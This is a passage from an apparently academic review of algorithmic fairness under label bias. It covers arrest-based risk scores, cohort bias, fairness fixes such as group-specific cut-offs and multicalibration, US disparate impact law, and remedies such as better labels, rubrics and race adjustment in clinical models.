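A model that uses only past arrests makes the same prediction for two people with the same arrest record, even if one lives in a more heavily policed area. If an analyst adds the area to the model, it correctly predicts more arrests for the person in the heavily policed area. But that person is likely to commit fewer offences than the other, so the model now ranks the two in the wrong order for predicting crime.

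### When an extra input makes predictions worse

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general condition for this. Let D be the change in a person's prediction when the analyst adds a new input, L the label and Y the target. With unlimited data and a model that fits the label as well as possible, D averages zero among people whose other inputs are the same. The mean squared error then changes as follows:

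change in error against the label = −mean(D²)

change in error against the target = mean(D²) − 2 × mean(D × Y)

They prove that adding D can never raise the error in predicting the label, which is why adding information seems safe. But it lowers the error in predicting the target, Y, only if D is related strongly enough to Y. If people with the same other inputs tend to have a lower Y when D is higher, or if the two are unrelated, adding D makes predictions of Y worse.

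In the simplest case, where the prediction changes linearly with the new input, an analyst can check whether the input is related to the label and the target in opposite directions among otherwise similar people. If it is, the analyst should leave it out. In the policing example, the area is positively related to arrests and negatively related to offending.

The formula also implies that an input can increase the error against the target even when the change it makes is positively related to the target. Since mean(D²) equals mean(D × L), an input reduces this error only if the change it makes is more than half as strongly related to the target as to the label.

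More information is safe if the label differs from the target only by random noise unrelated to the inputs. It is likely to cause trouble when an input is only weakly related to the target and both affect another input. Here, policing and past offending both affect a person's arrest record.

An analyst can measure how an input is related to the label, but usually has to assume how it is related to the target. To see how much the assumption matters, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict rearrest, using 25,918 felony cases from a large US county. One model used age and number of past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. They then simulated future offending under a range of assumptions about how it differed between districts.

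The simpler model ranked people better whenever those in heavily policed districts were less likely to offend than others of the same age with the same number of arrests. The larger model did better when they were sufficiently more likely to offend. We cannot tell from the real records which assumption is correct, because they show only arrests. The same uncertainty applies to a random forest, and leaving out the district may not be enough to prevent the error if the other inputs reveal where people live.

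Health data allow a stronger test because they contain a measure closer to the target. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues returned to the care management problem, using a synthetic data set that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict future costs, one using 128 measures of current health and the other using 150 inputs, including past costs, age, sex and race. They then checked how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases the following year.

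At every programme size, the smaller model found more of these high-need patients and selected more Black patients. Past costs help predict future costs, but between two equally ill patients, the one with higher past costs may have better access to care. The smaller model also left out age, sex and race, so the test cannot show how much of the harm came from using past costs.

### Predicting arrests for a younger generation

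A risk score can also fail because the world changes after its developers collect the data. Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023), in *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, studied 1,057 people who grew up in Chicago. They trained models on people born between 1979 and 1988 to predict who would be arrested between the ages of 17 and 24, then applied the models to people born in the mid-1990s, who came of age after a long fall in arrests.

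The models were well calibrated for the older cohort but greatly over-predicted arrest for the younger one. One model was a logistic regression on six well-known risk factors, including sex, race, self-control and family poverty. Another used 35 inputs in a lasso, a regression that shrinks its coefficients to avoid fitting noise. The last column of the table gives results for arrests between ages 19 and 24. For these predictions, the models could also use whether someone had been arrested at 17 or 18.

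| Model | Over-prediction for the younger cohort | Range across racial groups | Over-prediction with earlier arrest as an input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 89% | 67% to 122% | 67% |
| Lasso | 56% | 43% to 79% | 35% |

Montana and colleagues call this cohort bias. Because it appeared among Black, Latino and white participants alike, they conclude that it is distinct from racial bias. An audit that compared only racial groups could miss most of it, because subtracting one group's average from another's would largely cancel out the error.

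A random forest gave similar results. The over-prediction is fitting error when measured against the younger cohort's arrests, and a flexible model can often reduce such error. Here, though, a forest could only learn the older cohort's patterns more closely, because the training data contained nobody from the younger cohort. Adding neighbourhood data from several points in childhood did not help either.

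Lowering everyone's predictions by the same amount would not have been enough, because the relationships between the risk factors and arrest had changed. Having a caregiver who was a first-generation immigrant was associated with a lower risk of arrest in the older cohort and a higher risk in the younger one. Growing up with a single caregiver was a much stronger predictor of arrest in the younger cohort.

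The models also differed on who was at highest risk. Montana and colleagues trained models on each cohort and used both to rank the younger people. On average, only 53% of the people in one model's top quarter were also in the other's. The researchers attribute this to cohort bias because different algorithms trained on the older cohort agreed much more closely. However, those algorithms were all trained on the same people. With so small a sample, models trained on two different sets of people could differ substantially by chance, even if nothing had changed between the generations.

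Part of the over-prediction concerns the label, which records arrests rather than offending. Montana and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the same data, which found that changes in behaviour and policing contributed about equally to the differences in arrests between cohorts. If so, the models overstated the younger cohort's offending by less than they overstated its arrests. Retraining on recent records would correct the arrest predictions, but where police had become less likely to arrest people for the same conduct, anyone using the new predictions to measure crime would mistake that change for a fall in crime.

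## Fairness fixes that change only the model

Many fairness methods change only how an analyst fits a model or turns its scores into decisions, and leave the records, label and inputs as they are. Organisations like these methods, as they like more flexible algorithms, because they don't have to collect new data. Most of these methods equalise something other than average prediction error, and nearly all treat the recorded labels as the truth.

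### How the fixes work

To apply a fairness constraint during training, the analyst picks a statistic, such as the true positive rate, and sets the largest gap between groups that the model may have. Exponentiated gradient reduction, which narrowed the gaps most in Gándara and colleagues' study of college students, works in rounds. It fits a model, measures the gap in the training records, increases the penalty for the errors that contribute to the gap, and fits again. The result is usually a mixture of models, one of which is chosen at random for each case. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, point out that a rejected applicant could then get a loan by applying again.

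Another option is to keep the model and give each group its own cut-off:

1. Train the most accurate model available, without a constraint.
2. On records kept out of training, work out each group's true and false positive rates at every cut-off.
3. Find the combinations of the two rates that every group can reach, and choose the one that costs the least accuracy.
4. Apply the cut-offs that produce this combination, using chance where no single cut-off does.

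In the earlier example of a rearrest score calibrated by group, the false positive rate was 30% in group A and 12.5% in group B. To equalise both error rates, a court would randomly choose about 30 of A's 100 high scorers to treat as low-risk and about 15 of B's 150 low scorers to treat as high-risk. Both groups would then have a false positive rate of 21% and a false negative rate of 51%, but wrong classifications would rise from 120 to about 138. The adjustment corrects no error in the scores, because they had no group-level prediction bias.

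Analysts can also adjust the scores directly. A multicalibration algorithm looks for any group and score range in which the average prediction differs from the average recorded outcome, shifts those predictions to match, and repeats until no large differences remain. Of these fixes, it comes closest to targeting group-level prediction bias, but it can remove only fitting error.

An analyst can train many slightly different models, discard those that perform worse than the current model, and pick the one with the smallest disparity between groups.

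| Fix | What it usually equalises | Labels it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint during training | Error rates or selection rates | Training labels (none for selection rates) |
| Separate cut-offs | Error rates | Labels in held-out records |
| Recalibration by subgroup | Average prediction and average outcome in each group and score range | Labels in held-out records |
| Search among accurate models | Selection rates, or sometimes false negative rates | Recorded labels, to judge performance |

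### Cut-offs compared with constrained training

Separate cut-offs are so simple that researchers long assumed they could find a better method, and they published hundreds of papers proposing alternatives. Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested that assumption in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, using five prediction tasks from US census surveys and one from a survey of medical spending. They trained 11,000 models, including logistic regressions, random forests, boosted trees and neural networks, with and without methods that alter the data or the training to make a model fairer.

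For each task, they took the single most accurate model and gave each racial group its own cut-off, allowing error-rate gaps of various sizes between the groups. At every gap size, the adjusted model matched or beat all the other models.

According to Cruz and Hardt, earlier comparisons had often been unfair to the simple method. Some gave the new method a better underlying model. Others let the new method meet its constraint approximately while requiring the cut-offs to produce exact equality, which reduces accuracy more. To compare the models fairly, Cruz and Hardt first undid each constraint by choosing the cut-offs that made the model most accurate. This showed how good its underlying scores were. They could then compare models at the same size of gap.

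Boosted trees, which are more flexible than logistic regression, produced the most accurate model in all five census tasks. In the two tasks that the paper shows in detail, no logistic regression came near the best combinations of accuracy and fairness. In three of the five tasks, the best boosted trees came from a fairness method, so such methods can sometimes improve the scores themselves. But accuracy alone did not equalise error rates, and before adjustment the best income model had a gap of 38 percentage points across four racial groups.

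In theory, applying cut-offs to nearly perfect probabilities is nearly the best way to equalise error rates, which could explain the result. Boosted trees may come close to the best possible predictions on tabular data. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) found that constrained training could be more accurate than adjustment after training, but in most cases could not make the gaps as small.

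Separate cut-offs also require the decision-maker to use each person's group, which US lenders are not allowed to do. They therefore can't use the best-performing method, even though lending is one of the settings where people most want it.

### When recalibration by subgroup helps

Błasiok and colleagues' theorem suggests that minimising loss may already calibrate a model for many groups at once. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, tested how often this happens in practice. They trained more than 1,000 models on five tabular data sets and ran multicalibration algorithms on the models more than 40,000 times. Each data set had 10 to 20 overlapping groups, such as Black women or married people over 60. They mainly measured calibration error in the group where it was highest.

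Models that were well calibrated overall were usually well calibrated by subgroup too. On the medical spending survey, the worst group's error was 0.083 for both logistic regression and a random forest, so replacing the regression with the forest would not have reduced it. Multicalibration did not improve either model.

Multicalibration cut naive Bayes's error from 0.287 to 0.104. Isotonic regression, a standard recalibration method that ignores groups, cut the original error to 0.122, so most of the problem was poor calibration in general.

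Mortgage records were one exception, where multicalibration lowered the worst group's error by 0.03 to 0.07 even for regressions, forests and neural networks. It also helped in five of six experiments with images and text. In one, on images of tissue samples, the error fell from 0.07 to 0.02. Multicalibration algorithms need records that the analyst could otherwise have used for training, and setting these aside lowered the accuracy of neural networks on the mortgage data by about 2 points.

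Later work has concentrated on making the correction easier to use. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to the algorithms' rounding of predictions to a limited set of values at every step. The method in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* avoids this rounding. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) found that even weak labels, which give only partial information about the outcome, can improve a model trained on ordinary labels. Models trained on weak labels were worse calibrated at the start and had more room to improve.

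None of this removes label bias unless someone knows how the labels differ from the truth in each group. Hansen and colleagues cite Obermeyer and colleagues' health care audit as an example of the harm miscalibration by group can cause. But recalibrating the audited score against its label, medical costs, would have changed little, because the score was already close to calibrated by race for costs.

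### Fair in the records, unfair in the population

Selective labels cause a different problem, because a fix that equalises error rates among the people in the records may not equalise them among everyone else. Suppose creditworthy applicants in two groups have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. A bank has approved all of those in group A but only those scoring above 50 in group B. With a single cut-off of 20, the bank would accept 80% of creditworthy applicants in each group.

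Every recorded borrower in group B scores above 50, so a cut-off of 20 appears to accept 100% of B's creditworthy applicants and only 80% of A's. An analyst who wants equal opportunity at 80% therefore raises B's cut-off to 60. The rates now match in the records, but among all creditworthy applicants the bank accepts 80% of A and 40% of B. Before the change, it accepted 80% of both.

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, proved when this happens. After an adjustment for equal opportunity, the remaining gap in true positive rates is

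gap in the population = (TPR_A in the population − TPR_A in the records) − (TPR_B in the population − TPR_B in the records)

The equation holds because the recorded rates are equal and cancel. If past decision-makers accepted people from group A with less promising records than they required from group B, the gap favours A. Kallus and Zhou prove that the gap can still favour A when both groups were screened, provided that B's screening was sufficiently harsher over the relevant range of cut-offs.

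Kallus and Zhou illustrated the result with New York's stop-and-frisk records. They used a logistic regression to predict whether a person stopped by police on suspicion of carrying a weapon was innocent. They considered using this model to decide whom to stop, and adjusted it so that it wrongly targeted the same share of innocent people in every group. They then reweighted the records to match the city's population by race and police precinct.

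| Innocent people wrongly targeted | Equal opportunity | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|
| Every group, in the police records | 11% | 14% |
| White, citywide estimate | 11% | 15% |
| Black, citywide estimate | 14% | 17% |
| Black Hispanic, citywide estimate | 15% | 19% |
| Other, citywide estimate | 16% | 17% |
| White Hispanic, citywide estimate | 20% | 22% |

With equalised odds, the rule would also have missed 22% of white people carrying weapons and only 12% of white Hispanic people carrying them.

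The citywide percentages are rough and less secure than the proof, because they depend on two assumptions. The first, which is hard to believe, is that residents in general would show the same recorded signs of suspicion as the people police stopped in the same precinct and racial group. The second is that police did not act on anything unrecorded that predicts whether someone has a weapon. Rambachan and Roth analysed the same kind of records and showed that unrecorded behaviour can reverse the direction of the bias.

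Some comparisons of models are still possible with selective labels. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* shows that the observed data can sometimes be enough to establish that a yes-or-no rule is not among the best available, whatever the missing outcomes are. It then constructs an alternative that is more accurate for both groups without widening the gap in selection rates. The October 2026 draft does not yet include applications to real data.

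### Searching among equally accurate models

Two models can each misjudge 20% of applicants but misjudge different people, so one may reject far more women than the other. *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) uses this fact to make a strong case for changing only the model. Different choices of inputs, training sample, model class and random starting values can all produce different models with practically the same accuracy. Developers who select on accuracy alone may therefore produce a disparity that they could have avoided with practically no loss of accuracy.

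In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) worked out when a trade-off is unavoidable. They measure a model's usefulness as its true positive rate minus a multiple of its false positive rate. For example, if two groups of 200 people each apply for loans, and 100 in the first group and 80 in the second would repay, a perfect model approves only those 180 people. To equalise approvals, a lender could also approve 20 people in the second group who would default. They are about 9% of the 220 applicants who would default, so if the multiple is 1, usefulness falls from 1 to 0.91.

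For any model below 0.91, some rule with equal approval rates is at least as useful. Real models seldom get near that level. However, the rule in the proof can use knowledge of who will repay, while a lender has only the applicants' files. The theorem therefore shows that different base rates alone do not force an imperfect lender to trade usefulness for equal approval rates, but not that a usable model avoiding this trade-off exists.

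Laufer and colleagues also trained 10,000 versions of each model by changing the random seed or resampling the training data. They repeatedly drew 100 of these versions and each time picked the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on a separate data set. The table compares the chosen model with the average candidate on test data not used to choose it.

| Data and model | Change in disparity | Change in usefulness |
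|---|---|---|
| Census income, decision tree | −4.5 points | −1.1 points (not significant) |
| Census income, logistic regression | −1.7 points | −1.9 points |
| Census income, random forest, resampled data | −1.0 point | +1.2 points |
| Census income, random forest, new seeds | −0.6 points | +1.3 points |
| German loans, all models | −1.4 to +0.2 points (not significant) | −0.6 to +0.3 points (not significant) |

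The reductions in the census data are real but small. The forest was the most useful of the three models and had the largest disparity, but the search reduced its disparity less than that of the others. This result fits poorly with an argument in *Model Multiplicity* that more complex models leave more room for choice. But a forest averages many trees, so a new seed or sample probably changes its predictions only a little. A search that targeted disparity directly might find larger reductions.

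Gillis and colleagues search all linear models for the one with the smallest disparity, such as the gap in false negative rates between groups, while requiring that neither the overall false negative rate nor the overall false positive rate gets worse. This requirement is stricter than only keeping overall accuracy the same, and it protects the lender's profits, because wrongly approving a defaulter usually costs more than wrongly rejecting a good borrower. If no linear model can reduce the disparity on the given data while meeting this requirement, their method can prove it. On consumer finance data, they found that lenders' models can discriminate unnecessarily.

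In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a health care case study in which choosing among equally good models did not deliver the promised benefits. One reason they give is that structural biases can lead all of these models to rate some qualified people as risky.

This is expected with label bias, because the search keeps only models that predict the recorded label well. Black et al. and Laufer et al. both explicitly exclude the choice of what to predict from their arguments.

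### Why less disparity can mean more bias

Searching for a model that shrinks the difference between two groups' average predictions reduces bias only if the predicted difference was larger than the true one. Even then, the search can make the predicted difference too small.

Suppose a lender's records show that 60% of group A and 50% of group B would repay. The current model approves 60% of A and 48% of B. The lender finds an equally accurate model that approves 60% of A and 54% of B, which halves the gap in approval rates. If the records are right, the old model under-predicts B's repayment rate by 2 points and the new one over-predicts it by 4. If the records are wrong and 60% of B would really repay, the new model reduces the under-prediction from 12 points to 6.

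As with Blum and Stangl's constraint, nothing in the records distinguishes these cases, so a more equal approval rate is not evidence that the predictions have improved.

### The US legal test

US discrimination law gives these searches much of their practical importance. A disparate impact case has three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that a practice leaves a protected group worse off.
2. The defendant shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need.
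3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that an alternative would serve the same need with less discriminatory effect.

Congress wrote a version of this test into employment law in 1991. In 2015 the Supreme Court confirmed that plaintiffs can bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. The law was less settled for other kinds of credit. In 2024, Gillis and colleagues noted that lower courts and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had accepted such claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but that the Supreme Court had not ruled on them. Courts had rarely reached the test's third step, so they had given little guidance on what counts as an adequate search.

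By early 2025, several federal and state regulators had told firms to look for less discriminatory models. But in April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact liability. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and states have their own laws, but the earlier federal statements are no longer a reliable guide to what regulators will demand.

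Black, Kim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that firms should bear the duty to search for less discriminatory models, and should have to show that they made a reasonable search before using a model. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), which draws on 35 interviews, finds that US lenders have basic safeguards against discrimination that other industries largely lack. Upturn, an organisation that co-wrote the study, reports that lenders vary widely in how they test models and search for alternatives.

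Flexible models complicate the third step. Laufer and colleagues show that, if no two applicants are identical, a sufficiently complex rule can memorise one data set perfectly and select equal shares of each group in another. A plaintiff can therefore almost always produce a model that looks better on existing data but would be useless for new applicants. Laufer and colleagues propose that courts ask whether an alternative can reasonably be expected to perform as well in future, a test that will often favour simpler models.

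Caro and Nelson (2024) write in *The Arity of Disparity* that the traditional analysis looks only at whether decisions are equal across groups. A court could therefore prefer an alternative with more group-level prediction bias, as long as it served the business equally well.

### What a check of outputs missed in Barcelona

In many organisations, a model is only one step in a longer process. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audits how Barcelona's public employment agency matches job seekers with employers. An analyst at the agency turns each vacancy into filters and keywords, the commercial platform TalentClue returns matching profiles, and the analyst draws up a shortlist for the employer to choose from. The data cover about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings between 2017 and 2022.

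Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. An audit that compared only these figures would have passed the system, but the shares of candidates shortlisted showed a disparity.

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.5% | 9.4% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.79 |
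| Salary above €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |

The ratios for mid-salary and full-time jobs fall below the four-fifths threshold. Nobody aged 55 or over appears in the data, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. Adjusting a model's scores cannot help people the model never scores. These workers may never have registered, employers' requirements or the platform's age filter may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data.

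The agency could not find the cause. TalentClue does not disclose how it ranks candidates, and the agency does not record analysts' keywords or the profiles a search leaves out.

The audit could not find the cause either. It had no data on qualifications or experience, and 24% of the records did not state the candidate's gender. It measured disparities, so it cannot show that any prediction of a candidate's suitability for a job was wrong. Even the reassuring hiring totals are doubtful, because the agency does not systematically collect employers' decisions after they receive a shortlist. Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas, an auditing company with an interest in the broader and more frequent audits that the paper recommends.

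The results also depended on the year. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall shortlisting rate roughly halved. The audit found no record of anyone retraining the model or intervening to narrow the gap.

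## Fairness fixes that change the label, the variables or the decision

When refitting a model cannot remove an error, an organisation can change what the model predicts, what information it uses, or how people act on its predictions. The right remedy depends on where the error comes from, and most remedies need information that is missing from the existing records.

| Problem | Remedy | What it needs | Main risk |
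|---|---|---|---|
| The label is biased | Train on a measurement closer to the target | That measurement, for all kinds of people | The new label has a bias of its own |
| The label is biased and there is no better one | Keep only inputs with a clear connection to the target | Experts who can list what matters | The list leaves out something important |
| The records contain little about one group | Collect more inputs for its members | Money, time and people's cooperation | Some members get lower scores |
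| An input means different things in different groups | Include group membership | A sound label and legal permission | The model judges people by group averages |
| The predictions are right but the results are unacceptable | Change the cut-offs or the help on offer | Agreement about what to trade off | People may mistake a value judgement for a correction |

### Training on patients' pain instead of doctors' grades

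A study of knee X-rays shows how a flexible model can help once researchers change the label. Doctors grade knee osteoarthritis, a disease that damages the joint, from 0 to 4 on a scale that researchers developed decades ago with white British patients. In the US, Black patients report much more pain than white patients with the same grade, so earlier research pointed to causes outside the knee, such as stress.

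In 2021, Pierson and colleagues tested another explanation, that the grades miss painful damage inside the knee. The data covered 4,172 patients who had the disease or were at high risk of it. Each knee had an X-ray, a doctor's grade and a pain score out of 100 based on the patient's own answers. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (Grote and Keeling, 2022) uses this work as its main case study.

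The researchers trained a neural network on 2,877 of these patients, mainly to predict the pain in each knee from the X-ray alone. They also had it predict the doctors' grades and 18 other features, to steer it towards medically meaningful patterns. They then tested it on the other 1,295 patients. The table gives the pain gaps in points.

| Patients with more pain | Gap | Gap at the same doctor's grade | Gap at the same network score | Explained by grade | Explained by network |
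|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 | 9% | 43% |
| Lower-income patients | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 16% | 32% |
| Patients without a degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 8% | 30% |

The network explained 4.7 times as much of the racial gap as the grades did (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 11.8).

This improvement required both the new label and the flexible model. The 9% comes from a regression that predicted pain from the doctor's grade, with a separate coefficient for each grade. Changing the label without going back to the images therefore achieved little. A network trained only to reproduce the grades would have done no better, because even perfect copies would explain the same 9%.

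Neural networks can recognise race from X-rays, so this one might have learned only that Black patients report more pain. But within each racial group, its score predicted pain better than the grade did, so it captured more than race. Pierson and colleagues also retrained the network without any Black patients, so that it could not learn a link between being Black and being in pain. It still explained about a fifth of the racial gap in pain, 2.3 times as much as the grades did. Networks trained on equally large samples that included Black patients explained, on average, 4.9 times as much as the grades. Some of that further improvement could come from recognising race, and some from learning about kinds of damage that are more common in Black patients.

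The choice of measure could affect who gets a new knee. If surgeons considered patients with severe pain and a severe network score, rather than a severe grade, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify would rise from 11% to 22%. Pierson and colleagues call this analysis speculative because they did not observe how surgeons decide. They also could not tell which features of the knee the network uses. Its score explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grades. Grote and Keeling object that the study offers no causal explanation of the pain. They also raise the possibility, which they admit is speculative, that the network is less accurate for white patients.

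### When a better label is hard to get

Pierson and colleagues could use pain scores because a large research project had already collected them. Similarly, the maker of the health-care cost score already had the diagnoses it needed for a new label. But many organisations would have to pay for a new measurement, and would need it for people they do not normally examine.

A diabetes diagnosis, for example, depends partly on how often someone sees a doctor. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) used a US health survey that interviewed people and offered everyone a blood test. They trained a model on doctors' diagnoses alone and checked it against a label that also counted positive blood tests. The model underestimated risk in every group, with the largest errors for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. It included race and ethnicity, but that did not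 correct the label. A clinic with only its own diagnoses would have to test a sample of apparently healthy patients to discover the problem.

For some targets, no such test exists. Employers disagree about what makes a good employee, and nobody can count unreported crimes.

A new label can also introduce a new bias. Pain reports, for example, reflect stress and working conditions as well as damage to the knee. Pierson and colleagues reduced this risk by using only the X-ray as input, so a cause outside the knee could affect the network's score only if it was associated with something visible in the image.

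### Using only inputs that should matter

Without a better label, an analyst can still limit what a model learns from a biased one. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* tests this on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20, and the researchers treated these scores as the true ones. They then raised men's scores by an average of b points and lowered women's by the same amount, with b ranging from 0 to 2.5.

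They first tried a common approach, which is to convert the documents into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the content of a text. They fitted a penalised linear regression to about 1,000 of these numbers, without telling it anyone's gender. To see whether gender affected the predictions anyway, they used a language model to produce a male and a female version of each application, with different names, pronouns and other gendered details. On average, the male version's advantage was

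−0.67 + 2b × 0.91

The planted gap between men and women is 2b. The estimated probability that an applicant was male was 0.91 higher for the male version than for the female one, so the regression reproduced about nine-tenths of the planted gap. With b at 2.5, men gained 3.9 points.

The −0.67 is an advantage for women that existed before the researchers planted any bias. It probably arose because the embeddings missed some qualities that were more common among the women, so signs of being a woman served as a proxy for those qualities. A model with more information about applicants' academic records showed almost no advantage for women.

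Biased labels distorted admissions decisions even more. With b at 2.5, almost no women were in the top 20% of predictions. According to the paper, models can both inherit and amplify the bias in their labels. Using a cut-off could be one way this happens. Predictions usually vary less than the recorded scores do, so a gap of the same size between men and women can leave more women below the cut-off.

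Replacing applicants' names and pronouns with neutral wording didn't fully hide their gender. A model could still identify it from the embeddings with an AUC of 0.81, down from 0.996. Averaging the predictions for the male and female versions removed the measured advantage, but it also removed the −0.67 effect, which had partly made up for missing information about women. The resulting class included fewer women than the class the rubric selected.

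The rubric instead lists only what should count. The researchers worked with admissions staff to define 396 measures, such as grades in particular courses, the strength of recommendations and years of work in different sectors. Language models scored every application on each measure, and the researchers fitted the same kind of regression to the results. The male and female versions now received virtually the same predictions at every level of planted bias, whereas before they had differed by up to 3.9 points. The rubric model also selected the class with the best gender balance and the highest original scores.

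The near-zero difference between versions is unsurprising, because the rubric leaves out names and pronouns. The prediction errors are stronger evidence. The embedding model was more accurate than the rubric model on the biased scores but less accurate on the original scores, which is possible under Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' theory. An analyst who had only the biased scores would have wrongly chosen the embedding model. Both models were linear regressions, so the difference in accuracy came from their inputs.

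Some bias can survive in the weights, as the paper acknowledges. If women do more public service, labels biased against women will make public service look less valuable. The test also favoured the rubric, because the admissions officers based their original scores almost entirely on the qualities it lists. An employer with a poorer list would do worse, and no list would help if its items were biased, for example because referees praise men more warmly.

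### Collecting more information about one group

Poor information can harm a group even when its scores are correct on average. Reich (2021), in *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, considers a lender whose score is the best estimate of each applicant's ability to repay. If the score captures a share γ of the variation in ability within a group, the expected score of a member with true ability a is

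γ × a + (1 − γ) × the group's average ability

Suppose one group's average is 0, the other's is −1, and γ is 0.5 for both. Someone with an ability of 1 can expect a score of 0.5 in the first group but only 0 in the second. If the lender learned enough about the second group to raise its γ to 0.8, that person's expected score would rise to 0.6. Each group's average score is correct both before and after the change, so there is no group-level prediction bias in either case. The change improves the treatment of good borrowers in the group with the lower average.

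Reich proves that when groups have different repayment rates and prediction is imperfect, good borrowers in the lower-rate group can have an equal chance of approval only under one of two conditions. Either the group makes up a larger share of approvals than of good borrowers, as it might under affirmative action, or the lender's decisions about that group are more accurate. The proof uses the equation

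true positive rate = share of approved applicants who repay × approval rate / repayment rate

If one group's approval rate is low relative to its repayment rate, the two groups' true positive rates can match only if that group's approved applicants repay more often than the other group's. Reich calls collecting more data on the lower-rate group "affirmative information".

Reich tested the strategy on a US Census survey, predicting whether people would pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills two years later. About 93% of people with more than a high school education paid, compared with 89% of everyone else. At every cut-off, a logistic regression on income, assets and debt was less likely to approve reliable payers in the less-educated group than those in the more-educated group. Reich then used a much larger set of variables for the less-educated group, including food security, family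 structure and participation in social programmes, which lowered the mean squared error for that group from 0.098 to 0.092.

At first, a lower cut-off for the less-educated group raised its true positive rate more than the extra data did. But a lender required to use a lower cut-off for one group would probably become stricter overall. When Reich let the lender choose the most profitable cut-offs, requiring equal true positive rates modestly raised the rate for the less-educated group and lowered it for the other group. The extra data helped the less-educated group more than this requirement did, unless mistaken approvals cost the lender very little, and left the other group's rate about the same. With the extra data, a larger share of approved applicants also repaid.

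The extra data costs money, and it can hurt some applicants when a lender approves nearly everyone, because more accurate scores then push them below the cut-off. A real lender might also be legally barred from using some of these variables. Reich's variables include participation in social programmes, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination against people because their income comes from public assistance.

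### Including group membership

A missing entry in a medical record may be stronger evidence of low risk for some patients than for others. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied this using family history of colorectal cancer in 77,836 adults in the southeastern US, 69% of them Black. Black participants had a slightly higher rate of cancer over ten years (1.5% against 1.3%), but fewer reported a family history (5.9% against 8.4%) and more did not know their family history (7.2% against 4.4%).

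White participants who reported a family history had 74% higher odds of cancer than those of the same age who didn't. Among Black participants, family history made no measurable difference (odds ratio 0.98, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 1.29). A logistic regression without race assigned 26% higher odds to everyone with a family history. It underpredicted risk for Black participants and overpredicted it for white participants.

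Zink and colleagues then added race, along with an interaction that let the effect of family history differ between the groups. This improved calibration for both groups. The share of Black participants who were in the half with the highest predicted risk rose from 66.1% to 74.4%, so more of them might be offered screening. As in the lending audit, AUC barely changed, rising from 0.608 to 0.611 among Black participants.

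The study's main explanation is that family history is recorded less reliably for Black patients, but this can explain only part of the result. If Black participants had only left out some family histories, those who did report one should still have had a higher risk than those who didn't. Missing histories are also too rare to explain why Black participants without a reported history had 38% higher odds of cancer than white ones. If a tenth of them really had a family history, and it raised their risk by 80%, the group's average risk would be only 8% higher. Zink and colleagues acknowledge other possible causes, including other kinds of misreporting and unequal access to screening. Whatever the cause, race improved the predictions because it provided information that the other inputs lacked.

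Leaving out race can also affect individual decisions. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues assume that diabetes screening is worthwhile when a patient's risk is above 1.5%. Their race-blind model estimated the risk for a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5 at about 1.15%, but close to 2% of Asian patients with that estimated risk had diabetes. Under the race-blind model, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a worthwhile screening, and about 9% of white patients would have an unnecessary one.

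Race adjustment has drawn serious objections. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* describes an equation that raised estimates of Black patients' kidney function by about 16%, on the theory that they had more muscle. The adjustment made their kidneys look healthier than they were, which delayed diagnoses and eligibility for transplants. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* reports concerns that models that adjust for race judge individuals by group averages and make a social category look like a biological one.

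The kidney example shows why each adjustment should be checked against a trustworthy outcome, but not that race-blind models are generally safer. Even an accurate adjustment raises the concern that it treats race as biology. Better measurements of whatever race stands in for would address both this concern and inaccurate adjustments. In lending, adding race and gender corrected the errors in one audit, but US lenders are not allowed to use either.

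### Changing the decision

A decision-maker may want to help a disadvantaged group even when the predictions are accurate. *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) argues that this goal should affect how people use the predictions, not how they train the model.

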